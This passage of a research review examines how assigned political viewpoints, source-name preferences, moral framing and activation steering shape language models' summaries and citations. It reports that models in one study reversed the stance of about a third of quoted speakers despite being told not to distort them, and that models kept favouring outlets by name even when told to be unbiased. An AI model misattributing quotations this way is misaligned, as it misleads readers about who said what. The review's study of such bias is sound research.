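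| Model | LEFT prompt | CENTRIST prompt | RIGHT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.4 | 93.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 91.3 | 7.0 |
| Phi 4 mini | 17.4 | 90.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 89.4 | 6.8 |

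Given the same instruction, Grok 4 wrote a recognizably left-wing summary almost every time, while Qwen 3 did so about one time in eight. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, so these figures are better evidence of how much models can differ than of what a current model would write.

Every model had more success with LEFT than with RIGHT, by only 5 percentage points for Qwen 3 but by 55 for Ministral 3. Right-leaning summaries may be harder for models to write, or Gemini 3 Pro may need stronger signals before it labels a text as right-wing. With one judge and no human ratings of the summaries, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

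Scores were much lower for the FAITHFUL prompt than for CENTRIST. For the five larger models, between 41 and 44 percent of the summaries received the same label as the original article. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the low scores to the articles, whose slant is less obvious than that of text written to be slanted. Even when given the full text, the best of the nine models matched fewer than half of the articles' labels. A low FAITHFUL score is therefore weak evidence that summarizing removed an article's slant.

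### The drift to the center

When the judge did not give a summary the requested label, it usually labeled the summary center. It rarely labeled a summary right when the prompt asked for left, or left when the prompt asked for right. Kennedy and colleagues call this pattern center-collapse. They also found it in classification, where the commercial models labeled too many articles as center.

The high scores for CENTRIST are weak evidence that the models followed the prompt, because a model that ignored it and always wrote bland summaries would score close to 100 percent on CENTRIST and close to zero on LEFT and RIGHT. Qwen 3 came fairly close to that pattern. Only the scores for LEFT and RIGHT show that a model can change its framing, or its choice of facts, on request.

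Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training causes the drift. Models trained to avoid harmful or inflammatory text may use centrist wording even when a user asks for something else. Grok 4 seems to fit this explanation, because its developer, xAI, emphasizes that it should not refuse controversial requests too readily. The results in *The Neutral Mask* also fit, since the same steering made a base model partisan but left its alignment-trained version balanced.

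The experiment did not test this explanation, and the paper's conclusion that safety alignment "strongly" shapes political framing goes beyond its evidence. The models differ in size, training data and ability to follow instructions as well as in safety training. The four that drifted most under the RIGHT prompt are also the smallest, and small models may be worse at imitating a style from three examples. Llama 3.1's behavior also doesn't fit well with a general habit of caution. It was among the open-weight models most willing to label articles left or right, but only 7 percent of its RIGHT summaries were labeled right.

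Part of the drift could also come from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro. It was one of the commercial models that overused the center label on articles, and it may have missed mild slants in summaries, which could make every model look more centrist than it would to a human reader. This can't explain why Grok 4 and Qwen 3 scored so differently, since the same judge labeled both. A much better test would compare versions of one model before and after safety training, with both people and a model labeling the summaries.

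### What a single label hides

A label of "left" doesn't show how a summary came to lean left. The pro-cap summary in the invented example has no loaded words and slants through its choice of facts. Another summary could use the neutral selection of six facts but call the cap "tenant protection" and the builders "developers". A judge might well label both summaries left, although the first slants by selection and the second by framing.

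Kennedy and colleagues describe their subject as framing and say in their introduction that they will analyze word choice, but for summaries they report only the labels. The models could choose facts as well as words, and in 100 tokens they had to leave out most of each article. Their selection of facts probably contributed to the labels, but nobody knows how much.

Framing is also hard to separate from omission in studies of ordinary summaries. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) label a summary as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretive lens, whether by evaluative wording or by omission. They compare two summaries of a BBC article about meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages. The model's summary reports that a "growing scandal"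 over meat products has hit the country. The label "framed" covers both the loaded word "scandal" and the omission of the study and the three animals.

An experiment could isolate framing by giving a model a short list of facts and having it write from each viewpoint using all of them. If someone checks that no fact has been dropped or added, any difference a judge detects must come from wording, order or emphasis. Giannouris and colleagues came close to this design, but in their scenarios they gave the models an institution's goal to serve instead of a political viewpoint.

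### An encyclopedia with three editors

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, did measure wording separately, though in encyclopedia articles instead of summaries. They had GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 write about 27,000 articles without source documents. The articles covered the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia and, as a politically neutral comparison, ancient Babylon. Each model wrote about each topic as three different editors. The left-leaning editor had to foreground structural inequality and marginalized perspectives, the conservative editor had to emphasize traditional values and institutional continuity, and the scientific-neutral editor had to write in an evidence-based style and avoid advocacy.

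The researchers scored framing with 24 fixed word lists and no LLM judge. A list of words critical of colonialism, for example, includes "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession". The score is the number of matches per 1,000 content tokens. For each model and topic, the researchers sampled 30 subjects that all three editors had written about and compared the articles in pairs. The table gives average scores for four of the lists.

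| Topic and word list | Conservative | Neutral | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch colonization: critical words | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Dutch colonization: positive words | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Civil rights: progressive words | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Civil rights: conservative words | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The scores move in the expected directions, with the neutral editor in the middle each time. The average differences are small, at one or two words per thousand, but they can be larger for individual models. In one model's articles on Dutch colonization, the left-leaning editor uses 5.6 more critical words per thousand than the conservative one.

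Three models, three topics, three pairs of editors and 24 lists make 648 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 32 of them would look significant by chance, so Saeed and Razniewski divided the threshold by 648. 37 differences were still significant, so the personas very probably affected vocabulary.

It is less certain what the word lists measure. Some of the effect may just be the model repeating the editors' instructions, which contain several of the listed words. "Equity" and "marginalized" are in both the left-leaning instruction and the progressive list, and "heritage", "stability" and "traditional" are in both the conservative instruction and the conservative list. The list of conservative civil rights words also contains "Dr", "King" and "church", so naming Martin Luther King raises an article's conservative score. The critical words about colonialism are better evidence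 because the instructions don't contain them.

The lists may also miss a lot. In the BASIL study, general lists of polar or subjective words found fewer than 1 percent of the words in the passages that annotators had marked as lexical bias. Lists written for a topic should do better, but they can't detect order, emphasis or a hint such as "under the cap".

The researchers checked the accuracy of the articles as well, by extracting up to ten claims from each and having a language model compare them with Wikipedia. Their measure, precision, is the share of supported claims among those that the evidence either supported or contradicted:

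precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + contradicted claims)

For each model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between editors. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes what an article says but not how often it is right. This conclusion applies only to claims that Wikipedia could confirm or refute, because precision excludes the rest. The share of unverifiable claims varied more. For GPT-5-mini on Dutch colonization, it was 19 percent for the conservative editor and 28 percent for the left-leaning editor. The editors' articles in this check were not all on the same subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

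*LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper by Saeed and Razniewski, presents a website where visitors can see the editors' versions side by side. In its example, GPT-5-mini's article on the Malay people, all three versions cover the people's Austronesian origins, the sultanates of Malacca and Aceh, and contact with the Dutch East India Company. The left-leaning version has 13 matches with the left-leaning vocabulary, including words about kinship, customary law and rulers, while the neutral version has two. Few readers would take "kinship" or "rulers" as a sign of left-wing politics. The example shows a shift in emphasis from archaeology and scholarship toward social life more clearly than a political slant.

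Selection changed along with the wording. The persona applied at every stage, including the choice of section headings and of which linked subjects would get their own articles. When GPT-5-mini wrote about the same subject as two different editors, the two sets of headings overlapped by only 2 to 6 percent. Llama's overlapped by 77 to 98 percent, so the editor's viewpoint had much less influence on its outlines. The models had no source text, so there is no list of facts to show what each editor left out. Saeed and Razniewski state that their accuracy check does not measure neutrality or omission.

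They also argue that personas mainly affect contested topics, because they found only six significant differences in articles on quantum physics and the manga series *One Piece*. That comparison used fewer models, topics and word lists, so the totals of six and 37 are not directly comparable. Five of the six differences were for *One Piece*, including one larger than any on the historical topics. The researchers attribute this to the story's theme of freedom against tyranny, so personas can evidently affect articles on topics that are not themselves political issues.

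### Moral words that summaries lose

Moral framing presents an action or situation as right or wrong. Researchers often describe it with moral foundations theory, which *EMONA* (2024) applies to events in news articles. The theory sorts moral principles into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Different wordings of the same fact can appeal to different principles. For example, "Fewer tenants were forced from their homes" and "Landlords used their right to evict less often" both report that evictions fell, but the first evokes harm to tenants and the second evokes the legitimate authority of owners.

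*News is More than a Collection of Facts* examined how models summarize moral language when they are not assigned a viewpoint. In one article, environmental groups had condemned a US climate plan in strong moral terms. A summary saying that the groups "criticized" the plan would be accurate, but it would not convey how strongly they condemned it or that the journalist chose to quote them. The researchers think a summary should preserve this framing.

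The researchers tested five prompts on 60 articles, limiting summaries to 200 words. The plain prompt only asked for a summary, and the second also asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing. The other three added a list of morally charged words to keep, chosen by the model, by human annotators or by a classifier trained on human annotations. With the plain prompt, Llama 3 70B kept an average of 5.9 of the words that annotators had marked as moral. The request to preserve moral framing raised this to 6.5, the classifier's list to 8.8 and the human list to 10. Scores on standard measures of summary quality hardly changed when the model had a list.

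Eight media and communication experts compared the summaries of 24 articles. On preserving moral framing, they rated the plain summaries 2.8 out of 5 and those written with the classifier's list 4.0. Loss of moral framing made up 58 percent of their comments on the plain summaries and 2 percent of their comments on the others. Ordinary readers rated the two kinds of summary much closer together, at 3.15 and 3.40 on average. Any short summary has to drop some words, including moral ones, so these results do not prove that models avoid moral language in particular.

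Many of the losses involved quotations. Quotations made up 9 percent of the articles' text but contained 16 percent of the moral words. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations, and the plain summaries averaged 1.2. When a model paraphrases a quotation, it either tones down the speaker's judgment or repeats it in the summary's own voice. A partisan summarizer could exploit this without inventing anything, by quoting one side's moral language and paraphrasing the other's.

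The experts also found that some summaries added moral language to neutral passages. Such additions made up 3 percent of their points about the plain summaries, 14 percent when the prompt asked the model to preserve moral framing, and 23 percent when the model listed the moral words itself. The researchers suspect that a model without good guidance projects its own moral views onto the text. Poor guidance can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was 17 percent even with the human list of moral words. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking a model to preserve moral framing can lead it to add moral language of its own.

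### Assigning a moral viewpoint

No published study appears to have given a summarizer its own moral viewpoint, for example by asking it to summarize an article first from the standpoint of care and then from that of authority, or by conditioning it on a profile of values.

The tools needed to study this framing exist. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that recovered the moral foundations from models' internal activity, as well as "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompts that steer a model toward particular values, but it measured their effect in dialogue rather than summaries.

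The most detailed method is in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which steers a model's responses with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The method starts with a user's questionnaire scores, adjusted so that a value the user ranks below their own average is negative. A classifier then rates each value's relevance to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1. For each value v, the program multiplies the user's score u by the relevance r:

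sᵥ = uᵥ × rᵥ

The program multiplies the user's score for each value by that value's relevance to the question, then steers the model toward the two values with the highest results. The researchers chose two because using more tended to weaken the effect of each and make the text less coherent. Suppose a user scores 0.6 on security, 0.9 on independence and 0.8 on tradition, and the classifier rates their relevance to a question about rent caps as 1, 0.5 and 0. The results are 0.6, 0.45 and 0, so the program steers toward security and independence and ignores tradition.

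The profile in that study belongs to the user, but a researcher could use the same calculation to give a summarizer a fixed moral viewpoint. The method does not steer a request if the classifier detects no values in it, so the researcher would have to run the classifier on the article as well as the instruction to summarize it.

The effect of a moral viewpoint would be harder to measure than that of a political one, because a moral principle doesn't always favor one side. A summary written from the standpoint of fairness could stress that the rent cap protects tenants from exploitation, or that it makes owners bear the cost of a public problem. These summaries would slant in opposite directions, but a judge that looked only for moral language would score them alike. A judge that only labeled texts left or right could miss that both appeal to fairness.

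## Which sources and speakers are put first

A summary of several documents, or of one article that quotes several people, has to put someone's account first. An assigned viewpoint could influence whose account comes first even if it didn't change the facts or their wording.

Suppose a model has to summarize the rent-cap dispute from the web instead of from one newspaper report. A tenants' union has published a survey of evictions, and a landlords' association has published a study of building permits. The model makes four separate choices about how to treat these two sources.

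| Choice | How it could favor the tenants' union | Where a researcher would look |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving: which documents the model fetches | It searches for "rent cap evictions" but not for "rent cap construction" | The log of searches and opened pages |
| Relying: which documents supply the content | It takes most of its facts from the union's survey | Facts that appear in only one document |
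| Naming: which documents the summary credits | It credits the union by name but gives the permit figures without a source | The summary's citations |
| Quoting: which speakers appear, in what order and with which verbs | It quotes the union first and at greater length | The summary's text |

Citations are an incomplete record of a summary's sources, because a model can rely on a document without naming it or name one that it hardly used. If the user supplies the documents, the model doesn't have to retrieve any, and if there is only one article, the model's remaining choices are mostly about how to present its speakers.

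Verbs can favor a speaker even when both sides appear:

> The tenants' union pointed out that evictions had fallen, while the landlords' association claimed that construction had slowed.

> The landlords' association pointed out that construction had slowed, while the tenants' union claimed that evictions had fallen.

"Pointed out" presents a statement as true, and "claimed" leaves room for doubt.

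Nguyen, Dutta and colleagues found that giving models articles from left-leaning or right-leaning outlets significantly affected what the models wrote about topics such as immigration and crime.

### The same story under two names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor a source for its name alone. The study used twelve models from six developers, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. For the news experiments, the researchers generated pairs of stories with the same meaning but different wording, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked the models which story had higher journalistic standards. One set of outlets had 20 each from the left, center and right.

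The researchers scored each outlet by how often the model chose it:

preference percentage = comparisons the outlet won ÷ comparisons it took part in

A model that considered only the content would choose each outlet about 50 percent of the time. The larger models had strong preferences, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models had weak ones. The models with strong preferences ranked the outlets similarly, possibly because they were trained on much of the same web text. Khan and colleagues call these "latent source preferences" because they affect a model's choices even though no one asked for them.

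Models' preferences for sources depend on recognizing the source. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when the label gave its name, but only 53 percent when it gave its X handle. The preferences can also depend on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent for computer vision papers, which is sensible. The subject mattered less for news outlets. The researchers take no position on whether source preferences are good or bad.

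Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which sources they preferred, without showing them any stories. These stated preferences were stronger than those revealed by the models' choices between stories, and the match between the two varied widely across models and types of source. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favor news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but tended to favor those with more when choosing between stories. A model's stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of which outlets it will put first.

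### Choosing between real articles

In a case study with real news, Khan and colleagues gave the models three articles about each of 3,855 events from AllSides, one each from a left, center and right outlet, and had them choose one. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with an instruction not to favor any source. In three further versions, they swapped the names between articles, so a right-leaning article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

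Showing or swapping the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models preferred articles labeled with the names of left or center outlets, even when the text came from a right-leaning one. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left and center articles.

Models did follow instructions in a second case study, about choosing a seller on Amazon. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 Nano to focus on price, it chose the cheapest offer 70 percent of the time, up from 48.4 percent. When the prompt emphasized delivery time, it chose the fastest seller 69.3 percent of the time, up from 53.9 percent. It may be easier for a model to favor something on request than to disregard a preference it already has. Assigning a viewpoint is closer to asking a model to favor something, so it could well change which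 sources the model chooses, although Khan and colleagues did not test this.

Hiding the outlets' names from a model is a more direct remedy than telling it to ignore them. But without the names, the model can't attribute facts to outlets, so a separate step would have to add the attributions afterward.

The experiment has two main limits as evidence about summaries. The models had to choose one of three articles, whereas a summarizer can use all of them and give them different amounts of space. The question about journalistic standards also gave the models a reason to consider an outlet's reputation. A request to explain the event might make the outlet's name matter less.

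### What an apparent left lean means

The results with swapped names suggest that when a model keeps choosing articles from left-leaning outlets, much of the lean is a preference for particular outlets rather than for left-wing arguments. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, reached a similar conclusion about citations. The models they tested cited left-leaning sources more often than traditional retrieval systems did, and controlled experiments showed that this was due to the outlets' identities, not to left-wing content. The models could recognize an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but struggled to infer them from an article's text.

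The two studies differ slightly on whether content matters at all. Khan and colleagues say source names add to a skew against right-leaning stories, which implies that the names don't account for all of it.

A preference for an outlet may also reflect its reputation for accuracy. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, a paper revised in 2025, had nine models rate the credibility of news websites from 0 to 1. Left-leaning sites in their data tended to have higher ratings from human experts, so a model that simply followed the experts would lean left too. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the experts' rating from the model's:

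rating bias = model's credibility rating − experts' credibility rating

Seven of the nine models still favored left-leaning sites. Reputation among experts therefore doesn't fully explain this preference, unless the experts' ratings are biased against the left.

Newer models also lean left in which sources they cite first. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The search tool returned ten fixed articles for each question: three from the left, three from the center, three from the right, and one that contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory. Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer cited:

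partisan balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles counted

A score of −0.33 means one more left-leaning than right-leaning article among the first three. With no information about the user, the six models' averages ranged from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Hagar did not swap the outlets' names, so this result doesn't show whether the models preferred the outlets themselves or what they wrote.

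Counting outlets by their politics is therefore not enough to detect slant. A pro-cap summary and a default summary might both cite the tenants' union first, the pro-cap one because of what the union's survey found and the default one because the model had learned to associate the union's name with reliability.

### Quotations that change sides

A model can also attribute statements to speakers who did not make them. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 political topics. For each article, the model received ten short opinions, each under a different first name. The mix ranged from nine left-leaning opinions and one right-leaning to one left-leaning and nine right-leaning. The prompt described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral. The model could take any position but had to quote the opinions without distorting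 their meaning.

Still, between 33 and 38 percent of each model's quotations expressed the opposite of the speaker's original stance. In the rent-cap article, this would mean quoting a landlord who opposed the cap as praising it.

Of these changes, 67 percent went from right to left for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 56 percent did for GPT-3.5. The share was closer to half for the other five models, which is what random mistakes would produce. Political preference probably explains some of the altered quotations, but confusion about who said what could explain many of them. The definition also seems to cover accurate quotations attributed to the wrong person.

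GPT-4o labeled the quotations. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people, but that check covered only 150 articles, all on immigration and all written by the same model.

Yoo and Shin had models write articles from opinion statements, not summaries, so their results don't imply that a third of the quotations in a summary would be reversed. A summarizer usually works from a finished article that already gives the quotations context, and its prompt rarely says it need not be neutral. Yoo and Shin also let the models choose their own positions instead of assigning them. The relevant finding for viewpoint conditioning is that the models distorted quotations even though they were instructed not to.

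A faithfulness check can catch misattributed quotations only if it compares the speaker as well as the statement with the source article. For example, a summary could copy "The cap has helped families" accurately from the article but wrongly attribute it to the landlords' association.

Six of the seven models quoted left-leaning speakers more often than right-leaning ones, even though the sets of opinions were balanced overall. Coverage of speakers can also be unequal for nonpolitical reasons, such as the order of speeches in a parliamentary debate.

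### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) examined which sources chatbots choose when they search the web. Every day for the 18 days before the 2026 US midterms, the researchers asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with what the models searched for, read and cited.

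The models searched for different kinds of information. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for candidates' positions in only 6 percent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and looked mainly for positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote. These differences affect which facts a summary can include, since a model that never searches for positions is less likely to find a document that explains them.

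About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, and almost a fifth were to candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. When two models received the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10 percent of their sources. The audit didn't assign viewpoints, so if one model writes a left-wing summary and another writes a right-wing one, they could easily cite different sources for reasons unrelated to the viewpoint.

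Models also don't cite most of the pages they retrieve. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measured the share of search results that answers cite. It was 1.7 to 34 percent in records of real use, depending on the platform, and 10.6 to 40 percent in the paper's own tests. Some of the uncited pages may still have influenced the answers.

Naming a source doesn't necessarily tell readers who is behind it. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, examined 168 answers from seven chatbots and published the results in *Politico* in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7 percent, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself.

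| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four points. NewsGuard built the test around six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, so 48.2 percent is not an estimate for election questions in general. The company also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

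Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the chatbots may have had more left-leaning pages to find. This doesn't resolve whether a fair summary should give the sides equal space or space in proportion to what they published.

A determined publisher can influence which sources chatbots cite. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website that one man controls. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its election answers and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude first relied on established voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The political slant of an answer's sources can therefore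 come from what someone has put on the web, even without a viewpoint in the prompt or a preference in the model.

### Whether a chatbot's politics predict its sources

Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent figure on the American right. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) tracked four chatbots' answers on six races for two months and found that Grok leaned Republican. In Miyazaki and Thompson's audit, however, Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet. GPT used AP News most, Claude used Yahoo and Gemini used PBS.

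On this evidence, a chatbot's reputed politics are a poor predictor of which sources it cites. The comparison is limited, because the two audits asked different questions and the outlet a model cites most may supply only a small share of its citations. A right-leaning answer can also draw on the *New York Times*. The newspaper's article on a rent cap could contain all twelve facts in the invented example, and a summarizer could still choose the four that count against the cap.

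The mismatch can go the other way too. The US policy institute FDD (2026) reports that chatbots' answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite, so readers who follow the links may find more partisan material there than in the answer. Researchers therefore need to measure the slant of the sources separately from the slant of the summary.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have assigned a model a political viewpoint and then measured which sources it puts first in a summary. In the closest study, Yang and Menczer told models to identify as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican before rating websites' credibility. The Republican role made all nine models favor right-leaning sites, and the Democratic role made eight of them favor left-leaning ones. But the models saw only each site's address and had no articles to choose from. Khan and colleagues found that such stated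 preferences can differ from the choices models make. Tam's model cited different think tanks when steered left and right, but it was completing a sentence without any documents.

Hagar measured real choices, but gave the model a one-sentence memory about the user before each question, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." That sentence moved the partisan balance to the right by 0.125, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one of every five answers. The same sentence about a Democrat moved it to the left by 0.035, too little to rule out chance. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher had a much larger effect, raising the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points.

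The Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so they mostly moved the preferred publisher's article up. The GPT models cited about three, and often added the preferred publisher's article when they would otherwise have left it out. Much of the change in Claude's answers would therefore not show up in a count of cited sources.

With a few changes, Hagar's design could test the effect of an assigned viewpoint. Researchers would give the model a fixed collection of documents on a dispute such as the rent cap, with equal numbers from each side and some from neutral bodies. They would assign it a pro-cap viewpoint, an anti-cap viewpoint or none. The instructions would not mention sources or the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of political stances, already separates the user's influence from the assigned viewpoint's by varying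 the user's identity and opinion in one part and the model's persona in another.

Each of the four choices would need its own measurement. The model could search the collection itself, with a log recording which documents it opened. Researchers could measure reliance by adding a unique fact to each document and checking which of these facts appear in the summary. They could use Hagar's partisan balance to score which sources the summary names, and compare each quotation with the original for its speaker, length, position and verb. Repeated runs with no viewpoint would show how much the choices vary by chance.

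In half of the runs, the researchers would also swap the names on the documents, as Khan and colleagues did. If a pro-cap model still put the eviction survey first when it carried the landlords' association's name, the order would depend on the documents' content. If the model instead put first whichever document carried the tenants' union's name, the order would depend on which group the model associates with its viewpoint.

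## What makes an assigned viewpoint show more or less in the summary

Researchers who give a model a political viewpoint usually test its effect with a questionnaire, in which the model rates how strongly it agrees or disagrees with statements such as "Governments should limit rent increases." If a left-wing persona changes the answers, the viewpoint has affected the positions the model states, but the model might still summarize a report on rent caps exactly as it did without the persona.

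### How far personas move stated positions

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven commercial models with 12 personas and a baseline prompt that had no political content. Each persona was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words describing the beliefs the model should adopt. The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths. Each model responded to 70 statements ten times under each prompt, which produced 63,700 answers across all the models.

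The prompt explained about 88 percent of the variation in economic positions and 93 percent in social ones, while differences between models explained less than 3 percent. These shares depend heavily on the design, because the researchers chose personas that spanned the political spectrum. They point out that in an earlier audit of 26 models, which kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, differences between models explained more than 90 percent of the variation. But the new test would still have shown if a model resisted its personas, and none did.

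More radical personas did not always have a stronger effect. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle one.

Bernardelle and colleagues found that larger models responded more to personas. When the personas did not mention politics, the positions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 14 to 35 percent of the political map, compared with up to 49 percent for models with 70 billion or more. Adding right-wing authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction, but adding left-wing libertarian cues moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economic questions.

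These results seem to conflict with those of Kennedy and colleagues, whose models all had more success with left-leaning summaries than with right-leaning ones. Bućan and colleagues distinguish how far a model moves from where it ends up, which may explain the difference. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models by an average of 52 points, and the strongest left-wing one moved them by 38. But the left-wing persona left them 8 points from the left end of the economic scale, while the right-wing persona left them 11 points from the right end, because most of the models had started on the left. A judge that labels a finished summary left or right also measures where the text ends up.

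### Why answers and summaries can come apart

In a questionnaire, the model gives its own position without a source, whereas in a summary it reports the content of someone else's text. A model with a pro-cap persona could strongly agree on a questionnaire that the cap should continue and still include two facts for it and two against in a summary, as a reporter with firm opinions can.

The format also matters, and an assigned viewpoint may show less in a summary than in questionnaire answers. A questionnaire answer depends on the probabilities of a few labels, so a modest change in those probabilities can turn "neutral" into "agree". In Bućan and colleagues' test, the models chose the neutral answer 38 percent of the time without a persona and 2 percent of the time with the most radical left-wing economic persona. The researchers acknowledge that allowing only a single label may exaggerate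 how easily a model's answers change. In a summary, the source constrains every sentence, so the same change in probabilities might replace at most one fact of middling importance.

A summary can also change without any change in the model's answers to opinion questions. If a user asks for a brief on behalf of a landlords' association, the model can select and word facts to suit the association without adopting any opinion about rent caps.

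Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also in the experiment by Kennedy and colleagues. The strongest authoritarian persona moved all seven models' answers across the midpoint between liberty and authority, but only about 60 percent of these two models' summaries under the RIGHT prompt were labeled "right". The prompts and scoring differed too much for a strict comparison. No study appears to have assigned the same viewpoints to the same models and measured both their answers and their summaries.

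Assigned political viewpoints may also affect text tasks other than summarizing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open-weight models in 14 languages, found that political role prompts can change how readily a model applies a label and how well it performs on sensitive classification tasks. It also found that the language of the questionnaire had a large effect on the models' measured positions, especially their economic positions. A model's stated position can therefore vary, which makes it less reliable for predicting the model's summaries.

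### Activation steering step by step

Activation steering adds a multiple of a political direction to the model's activations as it writes. Researchers can change the strength of the viewpoint by raising or lowering that multiple, then compare the texts produced at each setting from the same article and prompt.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (0.8, 0.3) for pro-cap texts and (0.2, 0.5) for anti-cap texts. The direction is the difference, (0.6, −0.2). Steering toward the cap at strength 2 adds (1.2, −0.4) at every step, and steering against it at the same strength subtracts (1.2, −0.4).

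Another way to find a direction is to predict a known measure of ideology. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) asked three models to write from the perspectives of different US lawmakers. It then looked for attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, whose activations predicted each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score. This score places members of Congress on a liberal–conservative scale based on their votes. The best predictors were mostly in the models' middle layers.

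Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used this method to steer three small open models. For each selected head, the new activation is:

x′ = x + α × σ × θ

Here x is the original activation, θ is the direction that predicts the score, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary, and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model toward liberal positions and a positive one toward conservative positions.

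A single direction may mix several kinds of politics. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found directions for separate political concepts in eight open models and used them to produce responses with particular leanings. For the rent cap, an economic direction would probably make a cleaner test than one that also reflected views on religion or policing.

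### The same direction in three tasks

Zhang tested whether the liberal–conservative direction affected tasks other than writing as a politician. GPT-4o mini generated 240 one-sentence policy statements in the style of 40 lawmakers, on subjects such as abortion and military aid. The steered models had to identify each statement's political leaning and, in a separate task, rewrite it neutrally. They also had to predict whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

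Steering strongly affected how the models labeled statements, but it could have opposite effects on models of similar size. Llama 2 7B labeled most of the statements conservative when Zhang steered it far to the left, and most of them liberal when Zhang steered it far to the right. Qwen 2.5 7B usually behaved the same way, but Llama 3.1 8B usually did the reverse, labeling more statements liberal when steered left.

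The direction affected the simulated votes much less. Zhang concludes that models represent ideology in several partly separate ways, so a direction that works for one political task may not work for another. In a thesis also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) attributes the uneven voting results to safety training.

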